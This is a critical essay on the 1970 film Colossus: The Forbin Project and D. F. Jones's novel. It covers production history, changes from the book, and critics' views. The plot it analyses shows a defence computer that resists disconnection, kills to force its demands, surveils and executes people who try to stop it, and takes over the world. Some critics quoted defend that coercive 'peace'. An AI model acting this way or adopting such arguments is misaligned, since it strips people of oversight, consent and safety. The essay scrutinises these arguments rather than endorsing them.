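# Colossus: The Forbin Project (1970), the film of D. F. Jones's novel

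## What is the film, and how was it made?

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* is an American science-fiction thriller that Universal Pictures released in 1970, in some cinemas as *The Forbin Project*. Joseph Sargent directed it, and James Bridges wrote the screenplay from *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by the British author D. F. Jones. In the story, the United States gives control of its nuclear weapons to a computer, Colossus. Its designer, Dr. Charles Forbin, has sealed it inside a mountain in the Rockies so that nobody can tamper with it or switch it off. Soon after starting up, Colossus reports that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian. The two computers join and use the missiles to take over the government of the world in the name of peace, which they were built to keep.

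### Deterrence and the appeal of a machine

Jones had been a commander in the Royal Navy and had served in the Second World War. *Colossus* was his first novel, and it is unclear where he got the title. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park used electronic machines called Colossus during the war, but the government kept them secret until the 1970s, well after the book came out. According to Hackaday's *Computers of Fiction* (2024), Jones worked with computers in wartime Britain and took the name from there. Kali Wallace, in Reactor's *Colossus* (2026), found little about his service and says only that he likely heard of the machines at some point. The evidence probably supports no more than that, since any novelist could have taken the name from the ancient statue at Rhodes.

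Both the novel and the film take deterrence for granted. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making retaliation certain, and by the late 1960s it was the settled policy of both superpowers. Each had enough missiles to destroy the other even after a first strike, which strategists called "mutually assured destruction". Diplomacy changed this only slightly. An eighteen-nation United Nations committee negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty between 1965 and 1968, and it took effect in 1970, the year of the film. As Wallace points out, critics thought from the start that the treaty was too weak to bring about disarmament, because any country with a nuclear arsenal would want to keep the means to retaliate.

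The weak part of deterrence is the person who has to give the order. A president would have minutes to decide, perhaps on faulty information, whether to kill millions of people in reply to an attack they could no longer stop. An enemy who expected the president to hesitate might risk a first strike, and a frightened president might fire at a false alarm. In theory, Colossus solves both problems. It collects its own intelligence, decides what counts as a threat and launches without fear or anger. Because it is inaccessible, no one can talk it out of retaliating.

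Weiss, in *Eric Braeden on How Colossus*, gives the official rationale for Colossus much as the film's characters do: an unemotional machine working from facts should do better than hot-headed, fallible human operators. Wallace sees a less creditable motive in the same speeches, and takes the project as a way for powerful men to keep the weapons while escaping the blame for using them. The President, for example, says he is glad that the decision will no longer be his.

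The film came out two years after Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship, turns on its crew. Artificial minds had been screen villains for decades, often campy ones. Ben Burtt, an Oscar-winning sound designer, argued in a 2025 talk he gave with the visual-effects artist Craig Barron that with Kubrick's film the idea "was maturing into a more serious concept" (I See Dark Theater, *Burtt, Barron, and Braeden*, 2025). Kubrick's success also made thoughtful science fiction look marketable to studios. Kulon, in *Colossus*, thinks it "likely" that this success prompted Universal to buy the rights to Jones's novel, and Frame Rated's *Colossus* also counts it as a factor. Both are inferring Universal's motive, but the inference is plausible.

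### The makers and the cast

Stanley Chase produced the film. According to Kulon, Universal bought the rights and assigned Chase to the job, but according to I See a Dark Theater, Chase optioned the novel himself. Chase hired Bridges, who was early in his career and later directed and co-wrote *The China Syndrome* (1979), a thriller about an accident at a nuclear power station.

Sargent came from television. He had acted on Broadway and in small screen parts before he directed an episode of *Lassie* in the 1950s, and he then worked on one series after another, including *The Man from U.N.C.L.E.* and *Star Trek*. Kagan mistakenly lists *Colossus: The Forbin Project* as his first feature in *Visual History with Joseph Sargent*, a Directors Guild of America interview page. Free names two earlier ones in a profile for the magazine *FilmInk*: *Street-Fighter* (1959) and *The Hell with Heroes*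 (1968). Chase had produced the second, also for Universal, so he already knew Sargent when he hired him. Much of the cast and crew also came from the studio's television side, including the art director John J. Lloyd and the cinematographer Gene Polito.

The makers first planned to set the story in the future. Jones had set his novel in the 1990s, and the film's working titles were *Colossus 1980* and *The Day the World Changed Hands*, according to *The Forbin Project*, a catalogue page from the cable channel Turner Classic Movies. A future setting meant that Lloyd would have to invent everything on screen, down to the small props, which Burtt said turned out to be expensive. Chase proposed setting the film in the present instead. This saved money and made the story easier for audiences to get into, but the decision came so late that Lloyd had about a month to design the whole film, including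 the large circular control room.

Universal wanted a star to play Forbin and considered Charlton Heston and Gregory Peck. Chase held out for an actor audiences did not know. He reasoned that viewers think they can tell what a famous actor will do next, which would hurt a thriller shot in a plain, almost documentary manner. A 1970 audience would have expected Heston to defeat the computer. According to the TCM Classic Film Festival's programme note *Colossus*, Sargent also insisted on an unknown actor.

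They found Hans Gudegast, a German actor born in Kiel who had been in the United States since 1959. American viewers knew him, if at all, as Captain Dietrich, the German officer in the television war series *The Rat Patrol*. He was in Spain making the western *100 Rifles* when Chase approached him, and he used five days off to fly to Los Angeles for a screen test. In *Dr. Forbin, I Presume?*, Gudegast, by then Eric Braeden, told Gross that his agent telephoned a few days later to say that Lew Wasserman, the head of the studio, had loved the test, and "in the next breath" that the studio wanted him to change his name. According to Wallace, Wasserman himself insisted that nobody with a German name would star in the picture. In Frame Rated's account, Chase passed on the demand, but in Braeden's own accounts the agent did.

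He first refused, obscenely, to change his name. His wife, Dale, changed his mind by reminding him how tired he was of playing Nazis. Another German actor, Curt Jurgens, had warned him years earlier that Hollywood would offer him nothing else, but this was a lead role as an American scientist. He took "Eric" from his family and "Braeden" from Bredenbek, his home village. He remained bitter about the change and told Gross that giving up a name is like giving up one's identity, though he called the shoot an "unmitigated joy".

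Braeden had never cared much for science fiction, and at the time he found it hard to believe that two machines could hold a conversation. But he remembered the bombing of his childhood, and he told Gross that the script frightened him because both sides really had computerised arsenals, in which a mistake was possible. He played Forbin as emotionally restrained almost to the end because he thought of scientists as people absorbed in things outside themselves.

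*Colossus: The Forbin Project* was probably made after *2001*, which opened in April 1968. David Pynadath's *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007), a humorous series on film computers, states without giving a source that Universal made the film before *2001*, judged it too grim to release, and took it off the shelf only when Kubrick's film had succeeded. But Braeden came from Spain to test for Forbin while he was still shooting *100 Rifles*, a western that reached cinemas in March 1969. For Pynadath to be right, Universal would have had to cast, shoot and shelve its film before April 1968, almost a year before the western came out. Moria's review, *Colossus*, puts the production right after *2001*. Pynadath's story may still be partly true. Moria and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* both date the film to 1969, and the public did not see it until the spring of 1970,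 so Universal may have held the finished film for some months.

### Building the computer

The hardware on screen is mostly real. Control Data Corporation, then a leading maker of very large computers, lent equipment to the production as a form of advertising. According to Hackaday, the film's credits give its value as about $4.8 million. Wallace wonders whether the company knew that its products would be used to portray the villain.

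TCM's festival programme also lists Control Data as the lender. An unsigned trivia note on TCM's catalogue page instead identifies the computer in the film as the studio's own payroll machine, but the credit to Control Data is much better evidence. The film may also have used some other equipment. Hackaday repeats a report that a few consoles were surplus panels from the IBM 1620, an older and smaller computer, and thinks one is visible in the opening titles.

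Computers of that period were sensitive to heat and damp, both of which are common on a film stage. Hackaday reports as rumour that Control Data posted guards, kept the machines covered between takes and had climate control installed on the stage, and that studio workers resented a ban on smoking and drinking near the hardware. A more detailed version, which circulates without a source, includes seven gas heaters, five dehumidifiers and Brink's guards overnight. The exact numbers may be unreliable, but the general account is believable for a loan of that size.

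Despite that expense, the film shows little of its computers at work. The audience mostly sees their output on teletype printers, monitors, and a band of moving text like the news ticker in Times Square. Hackaday judges that the screen images were film projected from behind. This agrees with Braeden's memory that the Colossus monitor worked on the set, that the actors could read it as they played the scene, and that the effects department had nothing to add later.

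Much of the drama consists of people in one room talking by video telephone to people in another. The studio built the Colossus control centre and the White House situation room as two large sets on Stage 12 at Universal. Sargent ran both sets at once, with each cast appearing live on the other's screens, rather than filming each side separately and cutting them together. Frame Rated claims that nobody had tried this before on such a scale. The crew had to match light and colour across the sets and keep the cameras synchronised with the television pictures they were filming, and the script needed extra dialogue because two or three conversations might be happening at once. The arrangement let actors interrupt each other, and in the missile scenes the overlapping talk does a good deal to make the panic convincing.

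None of the sets had a ceiling, which left room for lights, microphones and high camera angles. According to Frame Rated, Albert Whitlock, who ran Universal's matte-painting department, created everything above fourteen feet. A matte painting supplies the part of a shot that the studio has not built. An American Society of Cinematographers article on Whitlock's career describes his usual method. He masked off part of the frame while the live action was filmed, leaving that area of the negative unexposed. The studio refrigerated the undeveloped negative while he painted the missing scenery, checking his shadows and brightness against short test strips. His cameraman then ran the negative through the camera again to expose the painting onto the blank area. Because both images were on the original film, neither lost quality through copying, but a mechanical fault in the second pass could ruin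 the take.

A matte painting normally works best when nothing in it changes. The film opens with Forbin walking alone and in silence through the interior of Colossus as banks of lights come on one after another into the distance. Only the nearest part of the hall was real. Whitlock had to paint the rest in matching perspective, then animate the painted lights to come on in time with the real ones, with shadows to match. According to Barron, Whitlock considered it the most complicated matte shot of his career. Wallace traces the design to the vast alien machine in *Forbidden Planet* (1956), a design Whitlock made darker and almost colourless.

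The exterior of the control centre where Forbin arrives is the Lawrence Hall of Science, a then-new science museum at the University of California, Berkeley. Barron, then a high-school student involved with computer graphics at the museum, was there during the filming.

Colossus communicates in text for roughly the first two-thirds of the film, then has a speech system built to its own design. Film-makers had usually produced computer voices by filtering an actor's voice through a radio, but Universal's sound department wanted something stranger and used a vocoder. Homer Dudley of Bell Labs had invented the device to transmit speech using less bandwidth. It measures how much energy a voice has in each of several frequency bands, transmits those measurements instead of the sound, and rebuilds speech from them at the other end. Bell Labs showed it at the 1939 World's Fair, and during the Second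 World War the American military used it in SIGSALY, a top-secret system for encrypting telephone calls between leaders. The rebuilt voice lacked natural intonation, which was a drawback for telephone calls but was the effect Universal wanted.

I See a Dark Theater reports that this was the first film to use a vocoder. Paul Frees, a prolific voice actor known for *The Rocky and Bullwinkle Show* and the Haunted Mansion ride at Disneyland, was the uncredited voice of Colossus. Braeden remembers Frees performing the part live so that the cast had someone to answer.

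## How does Colossus take control, and what did the film change from the novel?

Colossus has no body and, for most of the film, no voice. It takes over because people keep giving it what it demands. At the start it controls a nuclear arsenal from inside a mountain that nobody can enter, and it gets nearly everything else by threatening to use those weapons. Pynadath reduces its strategy to one rule: "If X does not give me Y, then nuke X."

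Most of the plot comes from Jones's novel. The fan blog Probe/Search summarizes the novel, and its summary includes the second computer, the link, the missiles, the pretended mistress and the sabotage, in much the same order as the film. Yet the blog, whose author read the novel 46 years after seeing the film and thought it awful, claims that the two share the characters' names "and not much else". Bridges mainly changed the characters and the world around them.

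### Handing over the missiles

Forbin seals the mountain with a handheld remote control. He walks out over a drawbridge, withdraws it, then lifts a safety cover marked "Danger Radiation" and presses the button underneath, which fills the gap behind him with lethal radiation. Colossus has its own nuclear reactor, so nobody can cut off its power from outside.

The President then tells the world that a machine has been in charge of its defence since three that morning. His speech follows Jones's closely, including the assurance that Colossus "cannot act at all so long as there is no threat". This is a weak safeguard, because Colossus also decides what counts as a threat. Forbin adds that Colossus has more than 100,000 sensors and communication devices, which monitor electronic transmissions worldwide. The government has therefore given up the privacy of its communications as well as control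 of its missiles, though it does not realise this for some time.

The novel's President has a better argument for the project than the film's. He quotes the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who said that a man may walk a tightrope safely for ten minutes but not for two hundred years. If human control of nuclear weapons must eventually end in an accident, waiting is dangerous too. The novel's Forbin, who is in his very early fifties and about the President's age, has doubts about giving a machine absolute military power, but the President is in a hurry. Braeden's Forbin is much younger and proud of what he has built. Wallace describes him as unwilling, for most of the film, to see that his great achievement is a terrible mistake. The change makes his downfall greater, because Jones's Forbin already feared at least some of what happens.

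The novel takes place in the 1990s, which Probe/Search works out from a character's remark that a theory of gravitation from the sixties is over thirty years old. The United States and Canada have merged into the United States of North America, South America has also united, and people have flying cars and disposable clothes. In a world where countries have been merging for decades, a single government under a machine is almost the next step. The film is set in the United States of 1970, so it doesn't prepare its audience for a single government in this way or leave thirty years in which someone might reconsider the idea.

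### The second machine

Within minutes of starting work, Colossus sends its first message: "There is another system." Forbin's team suspects a prank. The CIA director admits that his agency had seen signs of a large Soviet defence project but did not know what it was. The Soviets soon announce Guardian.

In the novel, Colossus's message is "Flash there is another mechanism", and it later orders the humans to restore communications "forthwith". The film changes the message to "There is another system". Probe/Search complains that all of Jones's Americans talk like a British caricature of Americans, and credits Bridges with fixing this. The rewriting matters most for Colossus, because the audience knows it only through printed words until it gets its voice. Its new message could appear in any status report, while "forthwith" sounds like a naval officer, which Jones had been.

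Colossus asks for a link to Guardian. The President agrees, hoping to learn what the Soviet machine can do, and the Soviets agree too. The machines begin with the multiplication table, which amuses everyone watching, but Forbin soon reports that they have gone "from the multiplication tables to calculus in less than an hour". After a few hours of printouts, his team has a new statement about gravitation and a confirmation of Eddington's theory of the expanding universe. The machines then switch to a shared language that no human can read, which prevents both governments from listening in as they had expected to.

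Christopher Noessel, a designer who reviews the technology in science-fiction films, objects in Sci-fi Interfaces' *Design fiction in sci-fi* that the audience mostly has to take Forbin's word for Colossus's intelligence. Before the link, the most Markham can report is that Colossus switched to a backup when a satellite lost power, which any simple automatic system could do. Noessel is right, but the scene depends more on the scientists becoming unable to follow the physics than on the quality of the physics.

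The film reached cinemas a few months after ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the internet, first connected two computers. Frame Rated notes that those computers could exchange data but could not interpret it. Colossus and Guardian face the same problem, and their different designs make it worse. Pynadath points out that the Soviet machine is decentralised and the American one centralised, the reverse of what the politics would suggest. The machines solve the problem by starting from arithmetic, which they already share.

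An essay in the University of Southern California's *Chaos and Control* treats the private language as a generational revolt, in which two products of post-war science reject their parents' quarrel and settle the Cold War on their own terms. Once it has a voice, Colossus announces that it and Guardian have become one. Noessel records that the merged machine calls itself Unity, though most writers still call it Colossus. The essay is therefore wrong to say that Colossus destroys Guardian soon after the machines pool their data. The merger leaves both countries without a defence of their own, whereas the destruction of Guardian would in a sense have won the Cold War for the United States.

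### The missile exchange

The President and the Soviet leader now worry that the machines are trading military secrets, and they agree to cut the link. For about fifteen seconds, a large map in Washington shows Colossus trying to reconnect. Glowing lines reach from one point to another and go dark as each connection fails. "It's trying to find an alternate route," Forbin explains. Noessel thinks this may be the first routing display in cinema. The engineers Paul Baran and Donald Davies had worked out only a few years earlier how a network could send information around damaged parts. Noessel also finds the map illogical, because the obvious way to isolate a computer is to cut the few lines that run directly into it, which would leave it no routes to test.

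When the machines find no route, they both demand the link back, and the leaders refuse. Colossus fires a missile at an oil complex in Siberia, and Guardian fires one at an air force base in Texas. The Americans restore their end in time, and Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas. The Soviets are still trying to reconnect Guardian when Colossus's missile hits Siberia.

Accounts of the death toll differ. Feo Amante's *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a page on a horror-film site, says the missile destroyed the complex and a town of 6,000 people, while Noessel writes of hundreds of thousands dead. The lower figure is more likely because it fits an oil town and because the machine says in the later broadcast that it has killed "thousands" in all.

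Both governments lie about the attack. The Americans announce that a test missile went off course and destroyed itself, and the Soviets blame a meteorite. The lies prevent a panic, but they also keep the public from learning who now controls the missiles.

In Jones's novel, the machines intercept both missiles, but the one over Siberia is only 25 miles up when its warhead explodes, and it burns a town near the target. Probe/Search finds the novel's geography absurd, since the missile bound for Texas comes down off the Atlantic coast, and considers the film's version much more believable. The film also makes the machine harsher. In the novel, the Siberians die because an interception came too late, whereas in the film, Noessel observes, people die because technicians who were trying to obey missed an unreasonable deadline. Everyone in the two control rooms then knows that trying to obey is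 not enough.

During the novel's missile crisis, the President's hair turns grey and his aide Prytzkammer dies of fright. Bridges left out the aide. The film otherwise looks like a documentary, and his death would probably have made audiences laugh.

### Forbin as hostage

While they still can, Forbin and Guardian's designer, Dr. Kuprin, arrange to meet secretly in Rome. Colossus demands to speak to Forbin, and his staff eventually admit where he is. Soviet agents arrive by helicopter and kill Kuprin, whom the machines have decided is redundant. The machines can't use a nuclear missile to kill one particular man, so they force the Soviet government to do it by threatening to launch one at Moscow.

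More of Guardian's scientists die in the novel, including its designer, there called Kupri, whom Guardian has beheaded for "anti-machine activities". Of these scientists, the film kills only the designer, which makes it easier to compare him with Forbin, the other designer, whom the machine keeps alive because it can use him.

Forbin returns to the control centre in California as a prisoner. On Colossus's instructions, his own staff install cameras and microphones throughout the building and grounds, and in the missile silos. He gives Colossus a tour, telling it, "I'll show you the rest of my cave." A terminal in his quarters sits on a rotating platform so that the screen can face him wherever he goes. Colossus sets his daily routine and even tries to correct how he mixes a martini.

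Just before the surveillance begins, Forbin talks to his staff in private one last time and suggests that Dr. Cleo Markham pose as his lover, so that she can carry messages if Colossus leaves them alone in bed. When Forbin negotiates for this privacy, Colossus asks how many times a week he requires a woman, and he answers that he wants one every night. In the exchange TCM quotes, Colossus corrects him, "Not want. Require", and he settles for "Four times." The privacy is one of the few things the humans get from Colossus by asking. Moria calls this perhaps the most ingenious way any science-fiction film has worked in a love interest, and reports that the print shown on the Sci-Fi Channel left the scene out.

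Critics disagree about what the film does with Markham. The *Chaos and Control* essay praises the control room, where women and Black and Asian scientists hold responsible posts, as nearly unique among technology films of the period. But it objects that Markham, who has a doctorate and helps run the machine, loses that work and is left to carry messages and undress. It singles out the shots of Susan Clark naked behind a carefully placed wine glass, and suggests that Colossus may be learning sexual desire as it watches.

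Noessel looked at the shots from the computer's point of view and formed nearly the opposite impression. He commends the film-makers for not having the machine dwell on Markham's body, because a computer checking for deception would learn more from hands, small changes of expression and kisses. He is more convincing about Colossus, since it has a practical reason to watch. But the essay is right about Markham's role, because the well-placed wine glass is there for the audience and is of no use to Colossus.

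Clark makes good use of a limited role. Moria credits her with a "spry, charming wit" that balances Braeden, and their scenes depend on it because they play colleagues acting out a love affair for a suspicious computer.

Jones treated the character no better in the novel. His Markham is a leading cyberneticist of thirty-five, and she is wearing only a shower cap when Forbin bursts into her sitting room. Mark Yon, in SFFWorld's *Colossus by D. F. Jones*, was pleasantly surprised to find a female programmer at the centre of a 1966 novel, but thought she ended up "useful but limited". He also found the book much franker about sex than the film. Jones's Markham is attracted to Forbin before the scheme begins, so she is only half pretending. In the film they start as colleagues and fall into a real romance because Colossus insists on checking the false one.

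Bridges also removed a traitor. In the novel Dr. Fisher, a senior scientist at the control centre, is a Soviet spy, and the strain of dealing with Colossus eventually breaks him. The film loses the good irony of a man still working for one side of the Cold War after the computers have ended it. But the characters' failures become harder to excuse without him, because the scientists are loyal and the two governments cooperate, and they still cannot get control back.

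### Two attempts to stop it

Nobody can reach the computer, so Forbin decides to disable the missiles instead. The two governments plan to replace the detonation triggers with fakes that Colossus cannot detect, which will take three years. In the novel, the idea of disabling the warheads during routine maintenance comes from Forbin's talks with Kupri before Kupri's death.

Because the existing plan would take three years, one of the programmers suggests a faster one. They will alter an ordinary test program to overload Colossus and feed it in during routine maintenance. Colossus survives the overload and has the men responsible shot outside their workplace. It orders that their bodies lie there for twenty-four hours before cremation and names their replacements, so the control centre keeps running. By this point Colossus can punish individuals for trying to stop it, and the people around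 it carry out the punishment.

The slower plan seems to go better. Colossus orders both countries to turn their missiles on the nations it does not yet control. According to Noessel, it can launch the missiles but cannot aim them, so it needs human crews at the silos. The conspirators celebrate, because this gives them an excuse to work on one warhead after another far sooner than they had expected. They install the triggers, and Colossus appears not to notice.

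According to Probe/Search, the novel handles this conspiracy better. Jones's plotters know that Colossus is tapping everything, including the hotline between Washington and Moscow, so they communicate only by courier and hide the plan even from intelligence agencies whose reports might reach Colossus. In the film, officials brief one another in the White House Situation Room, surrounded by telephones and screens that Colossus can access. This is a weakness in the script, though it fits these officials, who have underestimated the machine since they switched it on.

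### Would anyone build it without an off switch?

The most common objection to the story is that no government would do this. Moria finds it almost impossible to believe that the military would hand everything to a machine that Forbin has apparently never tested, and thinks a modern version would make Forbin the villain. *Chaos and Control* argues that the premise is so obvious and implausible that it leaves the film's warning "disarmingly ineffectual". Noessel finds nearly everything in the film believable except that the engineers would make it impossible to unplug their own creation. He wonders why the army never besieges the mountain, and why nobody tries to reopen it with Forbin's remote control.

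Pynadath gives the best explanation of why Colossus has no off switch, although he offers it as a joke about research funding. HAL, the computer in *2001*, comes from a space programme, and its designers included a way for an astronaut to shut down its higher functions. Colossus comes from a defence programme, whose designers worried more about other people than about the technology. An off switch would have given Soviet agents a target. It would also have weakened the deterrent, since an enemy might gamble that the President would use it. Jones gives roughly the same reason in the novel, that safeguards would make Colossus vulnerable, and Yon judges it "plausible, but not great".

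The missing switch is even more believable if, as Wallace argues, the leaders built Colossus to be rid of the decision whether to retaliate. A president who could stop the machine during an attack would again have to make that decision, in the same few minutes and with the same blame afterwards.

These arguments explain why nobody can turn Colossus off once it is running, but not why Forbin gives it the real missiles on its first day, when he could have run it for a year without weapons, or why nobody has a plan in case it misbehaves. Noessel finds everyone's surprise especially hard to accept, and says a few lines of dialogue would have dealt with it. A character could have said that there were plans for a machine as clever as its makers, but that Colossus was already much cleverer.

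Jones partly filled this gap in the novel, where Forbin voices his doubts and the President dismisses them. The *Chaos and Control* essay objects that such doubts are "strangely absent" from the film. Bridges dropped them when he made Forbin more confident.

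## What does Colossus demand in its closing address, and does its argument hold?

By the time Colossus addresses the world, it controls the missiles of both superpowers. Officials have been fitting fake triggers to the warheads, but they do not realise that Colossus has noticed. It hardly needs to persuade anyone, yet it still argues for its rule, and nobody in the film gets as much time to reply.

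Before the broadcast, Colossus orders that a successor be built. It turns on every graphic device in the control centre and produces drawings for a huge plant, which will take five and a half years to build and require blasting into the island of Crete. The island's half a million people must leave at once. When Forbin asks how Colossus will move them, and where, it answers, "If Man cannot solve that problem, I can," according to the dialogue Fehlinger (2001) transcribed for a mailing list of technology enthusiasts in *Colossus and the Singularity*. Forbin also asks what the new system is, but Colossus does not tell him. It demands a link to every commercial television and radio station in the world by ten o'clock on Friday, when it will announce its plans for mankind.

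### The terms

Colossus, now calling itself World Control, says that it brings peace, which may be "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death". People can choose to obey and live or disobey and die. Colossus says that it was built to prevent war and has done so, and that it will not permit war because war is "wasteful and pointless". It says that man has always been his own worst enemy, but that this will change because "I will restrain man".

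Colossus then detonates a nuclear warhead in its silo in each of the two countries, as a lesson to the people who tried to disarm it. The American explosion kills Grauber, the CIA director, who hears the alarm just as he lights his cigarette lighter. As Colossus announces the detonations, the film cuts to tourists, including a boy in a Colossus T-shirt, listening over a loudspeaker at an overlook near the mountain.

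In the rest of the address, Colossus argues that people should accept all this. It says it had to kill thousands of people to establish control, and that this will prevent millions of deaths. It predicts that people will come to see its rule as natural and defend it fervently out of "self-interest", which it calls the most enduring trait in man. It promises to end famine, overpopulation and disease and make the "human millennium" a fact, by extending itself into new machines that Forbin will help build. It expects people to say they have lost their freedom, but claims that "freedom is an illusion" and that they lose only "the emotion of pride". It adds that being ruled by a machine will hurt their pride less than being ruled by "others of your species".

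Published transcriptions of the address differ in a few words, but not in ways that affect the argument. In Noessel's version, people will come to understand the machine's "beck". TCM's version has "value" instead, which makes more sense.

Colossus also predicts that people will come to love it, and Forbin answers, "Never!" Pynadath says Colossus makes this prediction to the whole world. Wallace says it is speaking to Forbin, about him and everyone else, which fits better with Forbin being the one who replies.

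### The President's promise

The phrase "human millennium" is the President's. In his speech at the start of the film, which Frame Rated quotes, he hopes that people will "join hands and hearts across this great globe" to eliminate war, famine and suffering, leading to the human millennium, an age of universal peace and happiness. "This can be done," he says, "but first there must be peace." Colossus adopts his goals in the same order, imposing peace first and then promising to deal with famine.

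It leaves out the joining of hands. The President assumed that people would do these things by agreement, so he never made agreement a condition. He was asking his "fellow human beings" for a pledge, though Frame Rated treats the list as a second task given to Colossus along with the country's defence. The job he described for the machine was only to detect an attack on the United States and respond to it. A computer that did just this would have no reason to forbid a war between two other countries.

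The men who built Colossus preferred to talk about peace, though, and Colossus holds them to it. Glenn Erickson (2018), in Trailers From Hell's *Colossus*, contrasts HAL, which apparently malfunctions, with Colossus, which "works perfectly". According to Strange Horizons, humans start wars, so a machine that has to guarantee peace must control them. This turns peacekeeping into tyranny, but Colossus can reach that conclusion without hating anyone or misunderstanding its purpose. Its makers gave it one goal and left out everything else they would have wanted in a peaceful world.

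Noessel regrets that Forbin never asks Colossus whether it is at war with mankind. Colossus could probably answer that war means fighting between nations, and that its own killings are law enforcement. That answer would fit the wording of its goal but satisfy hardly anyone.

### Consent and the count of the dead

A robber who demands your money or your life also offers a choice, and most people think that a promise made at gunpoint does not bind. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes disagreed, arguing in *Leviathan* (1651) that a conquered people who submit to save their lives do authorise their conqueror, since people accept every government partly out of fear. That argument favours Colossus, but Hobbes's subjects owe obedience only while their ruler protects them, and Colossus killed the Siberian townspeople although they had defied nobody. Its promises about the future are also unreliable. When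 Forbin, drunk, tells it before the broadcast that it still needs people, it replies that it needs some of man's skills and that "this position may change".

Noessel takes the machine's arithmetic more seriously. By his figures, war has killed between 150 million and a billion people, so a machine that thinks in numbers would readily accept even a million deaths to end it. He also points out that people already accept some coercion for the good of the person coerced, such as pulling a toddler out of traffic without asking permission.

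Fehlinger also defends Colossus's conduct, arguing that each of its violent acts is a response to some human provocation. He adds that Colossus apparently respects Forbin's privacy in the bedroom, while Forbin uses that privacy to plot against it. This defense is generous, since Colossus fired its first missile only because a line had been disconnected.

Pulling a toddler out of traffic is right because the danger is obvious and there is no time for anything gentler. Colossus shows neither, and nobody can check its claim that millions would have died. Noessel himself adds that mankind backed away from nuclear war without a mechanical dictator, through statesmanship, public education and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. One lucky escape does not prove that the danger was small, and nobody in 1970 could have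 known how things would turn out. Still, Colossus killed thousands of people to prevent millions of deaths that were only a risk.

Noessel's main objection to Colossus is that it never explains itself. A humane machine would show people its forecasts and take them through the alternatives, much as a parent comforts the child afterwards. Data Skeptic, a podcast on data science and AI, doubts that coercion serves the machine's own interests. A computer that rules by force has to use much of its capacity to work out how people might resist, so collaboration would be less risky.

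Colossus expects people to approve of its rule eventually, and it may be right. Later approval can be evidence that coercion was in someone's interest. For example, a person whose family forced them into treatment for addiction may be grateful afterwards. But their gratitude is good evidence only if they could safely have said the opposite. Colossus watches people, controls the broadcasts and has its opponents shot, so people would praise it whether or not it deserved praise.

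The prediction comes true in Jones's sequel, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), set five years later. Colossus has ended war and famine, according to a reader's review by markk, and a group called the Sect worships it as a god. It also experiments on people to learn about their emotions. Dellinger's *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (2019) describes a test of whether an artist will die trying to save the *Mona Lisa*, and he does. According to the publisher Hachette's page for the novel, surveillance is constant and art is banned. If later approval were enough to justify Colossus, the Sect's worship would also justify the experiments, the surveillance and the ban on art.

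### Freedom and pride

Colossus tells people to choose and then tells them that freedom is an illusion. These statements can be consistent if it means that nobody has free will, because threats would still work on people who act on what they expect to happen. But the claim would then give people no reason to accept its rule. Even if nobody has free will, a prisoner is confined in a way that a person in the street is not.

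Colossus more likely means political freedom, since its next remark is about people dominating other people. Its argument is stronger on this reading. Fehlinger points out that the American government built Colossus in the strictest secrecy and announced it only after switching it on, and that neither country put the decision through a democratic process. So the public lost much of its say over its own survival when Colossus was switched on, at three o'clock on the morning of the announcement, well before World Control took away what remained.

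Having little say is still better than having none, and the film has already shown that Forbin loses much more than pride under Colossus. His daily schedule from Colossus allows him fifteen minutes to shower and dress, and specifies his breakfast down to an ounce and a half of grape jelly. When he shouts that he wants to be free, Colossus tells him that he needs rest and should go back to bed.

Colossus's claim about pride is harder to dismiss. People resent a conqueror partly because he gains from their defeat and thinks himself the better man. Noessel presumes that a superintelligent machine would have no such selfish stake, and so would have a slightly better excuse for coercion than any human ruler. But Colossus tells Forbin that it is "a machine vastly superior to humans" and expects to be loved, which makes it about as vain as most conquerors. It also needs human help to rule, so people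 would still take orders from other people, who could now blame the machine. Soviet agents killed Kuprin, Forbin's own staff put up the cameras, and somebody will have to clear Crete.

### Does the film condemn the peace?

According to Frame Rated, Sargent wanted the audience to begin by fearing that machines would take over and to end by fearing that they would not. Frame Rated gives no source for this.

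That reported aim fits poorly with the film itself. Erickson notices that Sargent keeps cutting back to the sealed mountain, which raises the hope that somebody will blow it up at the end, as usually happens to a villain's lair. Erickson also found no profound observations about computers in Sargent's disc commentary. Even so, some viewers react as Sargent supposedly wanted. A commenter on FilmFanatic's *Colossus* began to follow the machine's logic and thought that "this might not be so bad after all".

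Noessel complains that the film treats Colossus as just another brutal dictator and never admits that its peace works. He argues that no more soldiers will come home in body bags, the risk of nuclear annihilation will end, and the United States can find a better use for the 20 per cent of gross domestic product he says it spends on defence. The real share in 1970 was under a tenth, though still an enormous sum. He is right that none of the human characters concedes any of these benefits. But the peace is only minutes old when the film ends, and Colossus has just made the case for it to the entire world.

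According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the film sides firmly with humans. Its subtext is "the usual" one, that people do better to stay human and idiotic, even at the risk of a third world war, than to surrender their autonomy to machines. The advertising took the same line, with a tagline, reproduced in Critic, Sir!, announcing an age in which "peace is compulsory" and "freedom is forbidden". But the film does little to make human autonomy attractive, since its leaders built Colossus and hide a nuclear strike from the public. The essay in *Chaos and Control* describes "weary defeatism" in the ending, with humanity destroyed in order to be saved.

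Wallace compares the address with Klaatu's ultimatum in *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951). Klaatu, a visitor from space, tells the nations that robot police will destroy the Earth if they take their violence to other planets. Wallace argues that in both films people can imagine an end to war only under the threat of something even more terrible. Erickson is just as critical of Klaatu's robot, Gort, which he calls an extortionist. Unlike Colossus, which intends to stay and rule, Klaatu at least goes home and lets people run their own planet.

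Wallace's reading explains the most because it also covers the peace before Colossus, which depended on threatening the same civilians with the same missiles. Anyone who accepted deterrence in 1970 would have found it hard to object to the threat itself, though they could object to Colossus making it.

### "Never!" and "Never?"

The critic Danny Peary, quoted by FilmFanatic, finds the film's answer to Colossus in Forbin's character. He argues that in both *2001* and this film, man "must regain his human nature" before he can challenge the computer. Forbin does so through his nights with Markham and his fight for the freedom to make even trivial choices, though Peary adds that it may be too late. Peary's reading suits Braeden's restrained performance and explains why Forbin, who has no counter-argument and does not look for one, answers a long argument with a single word.

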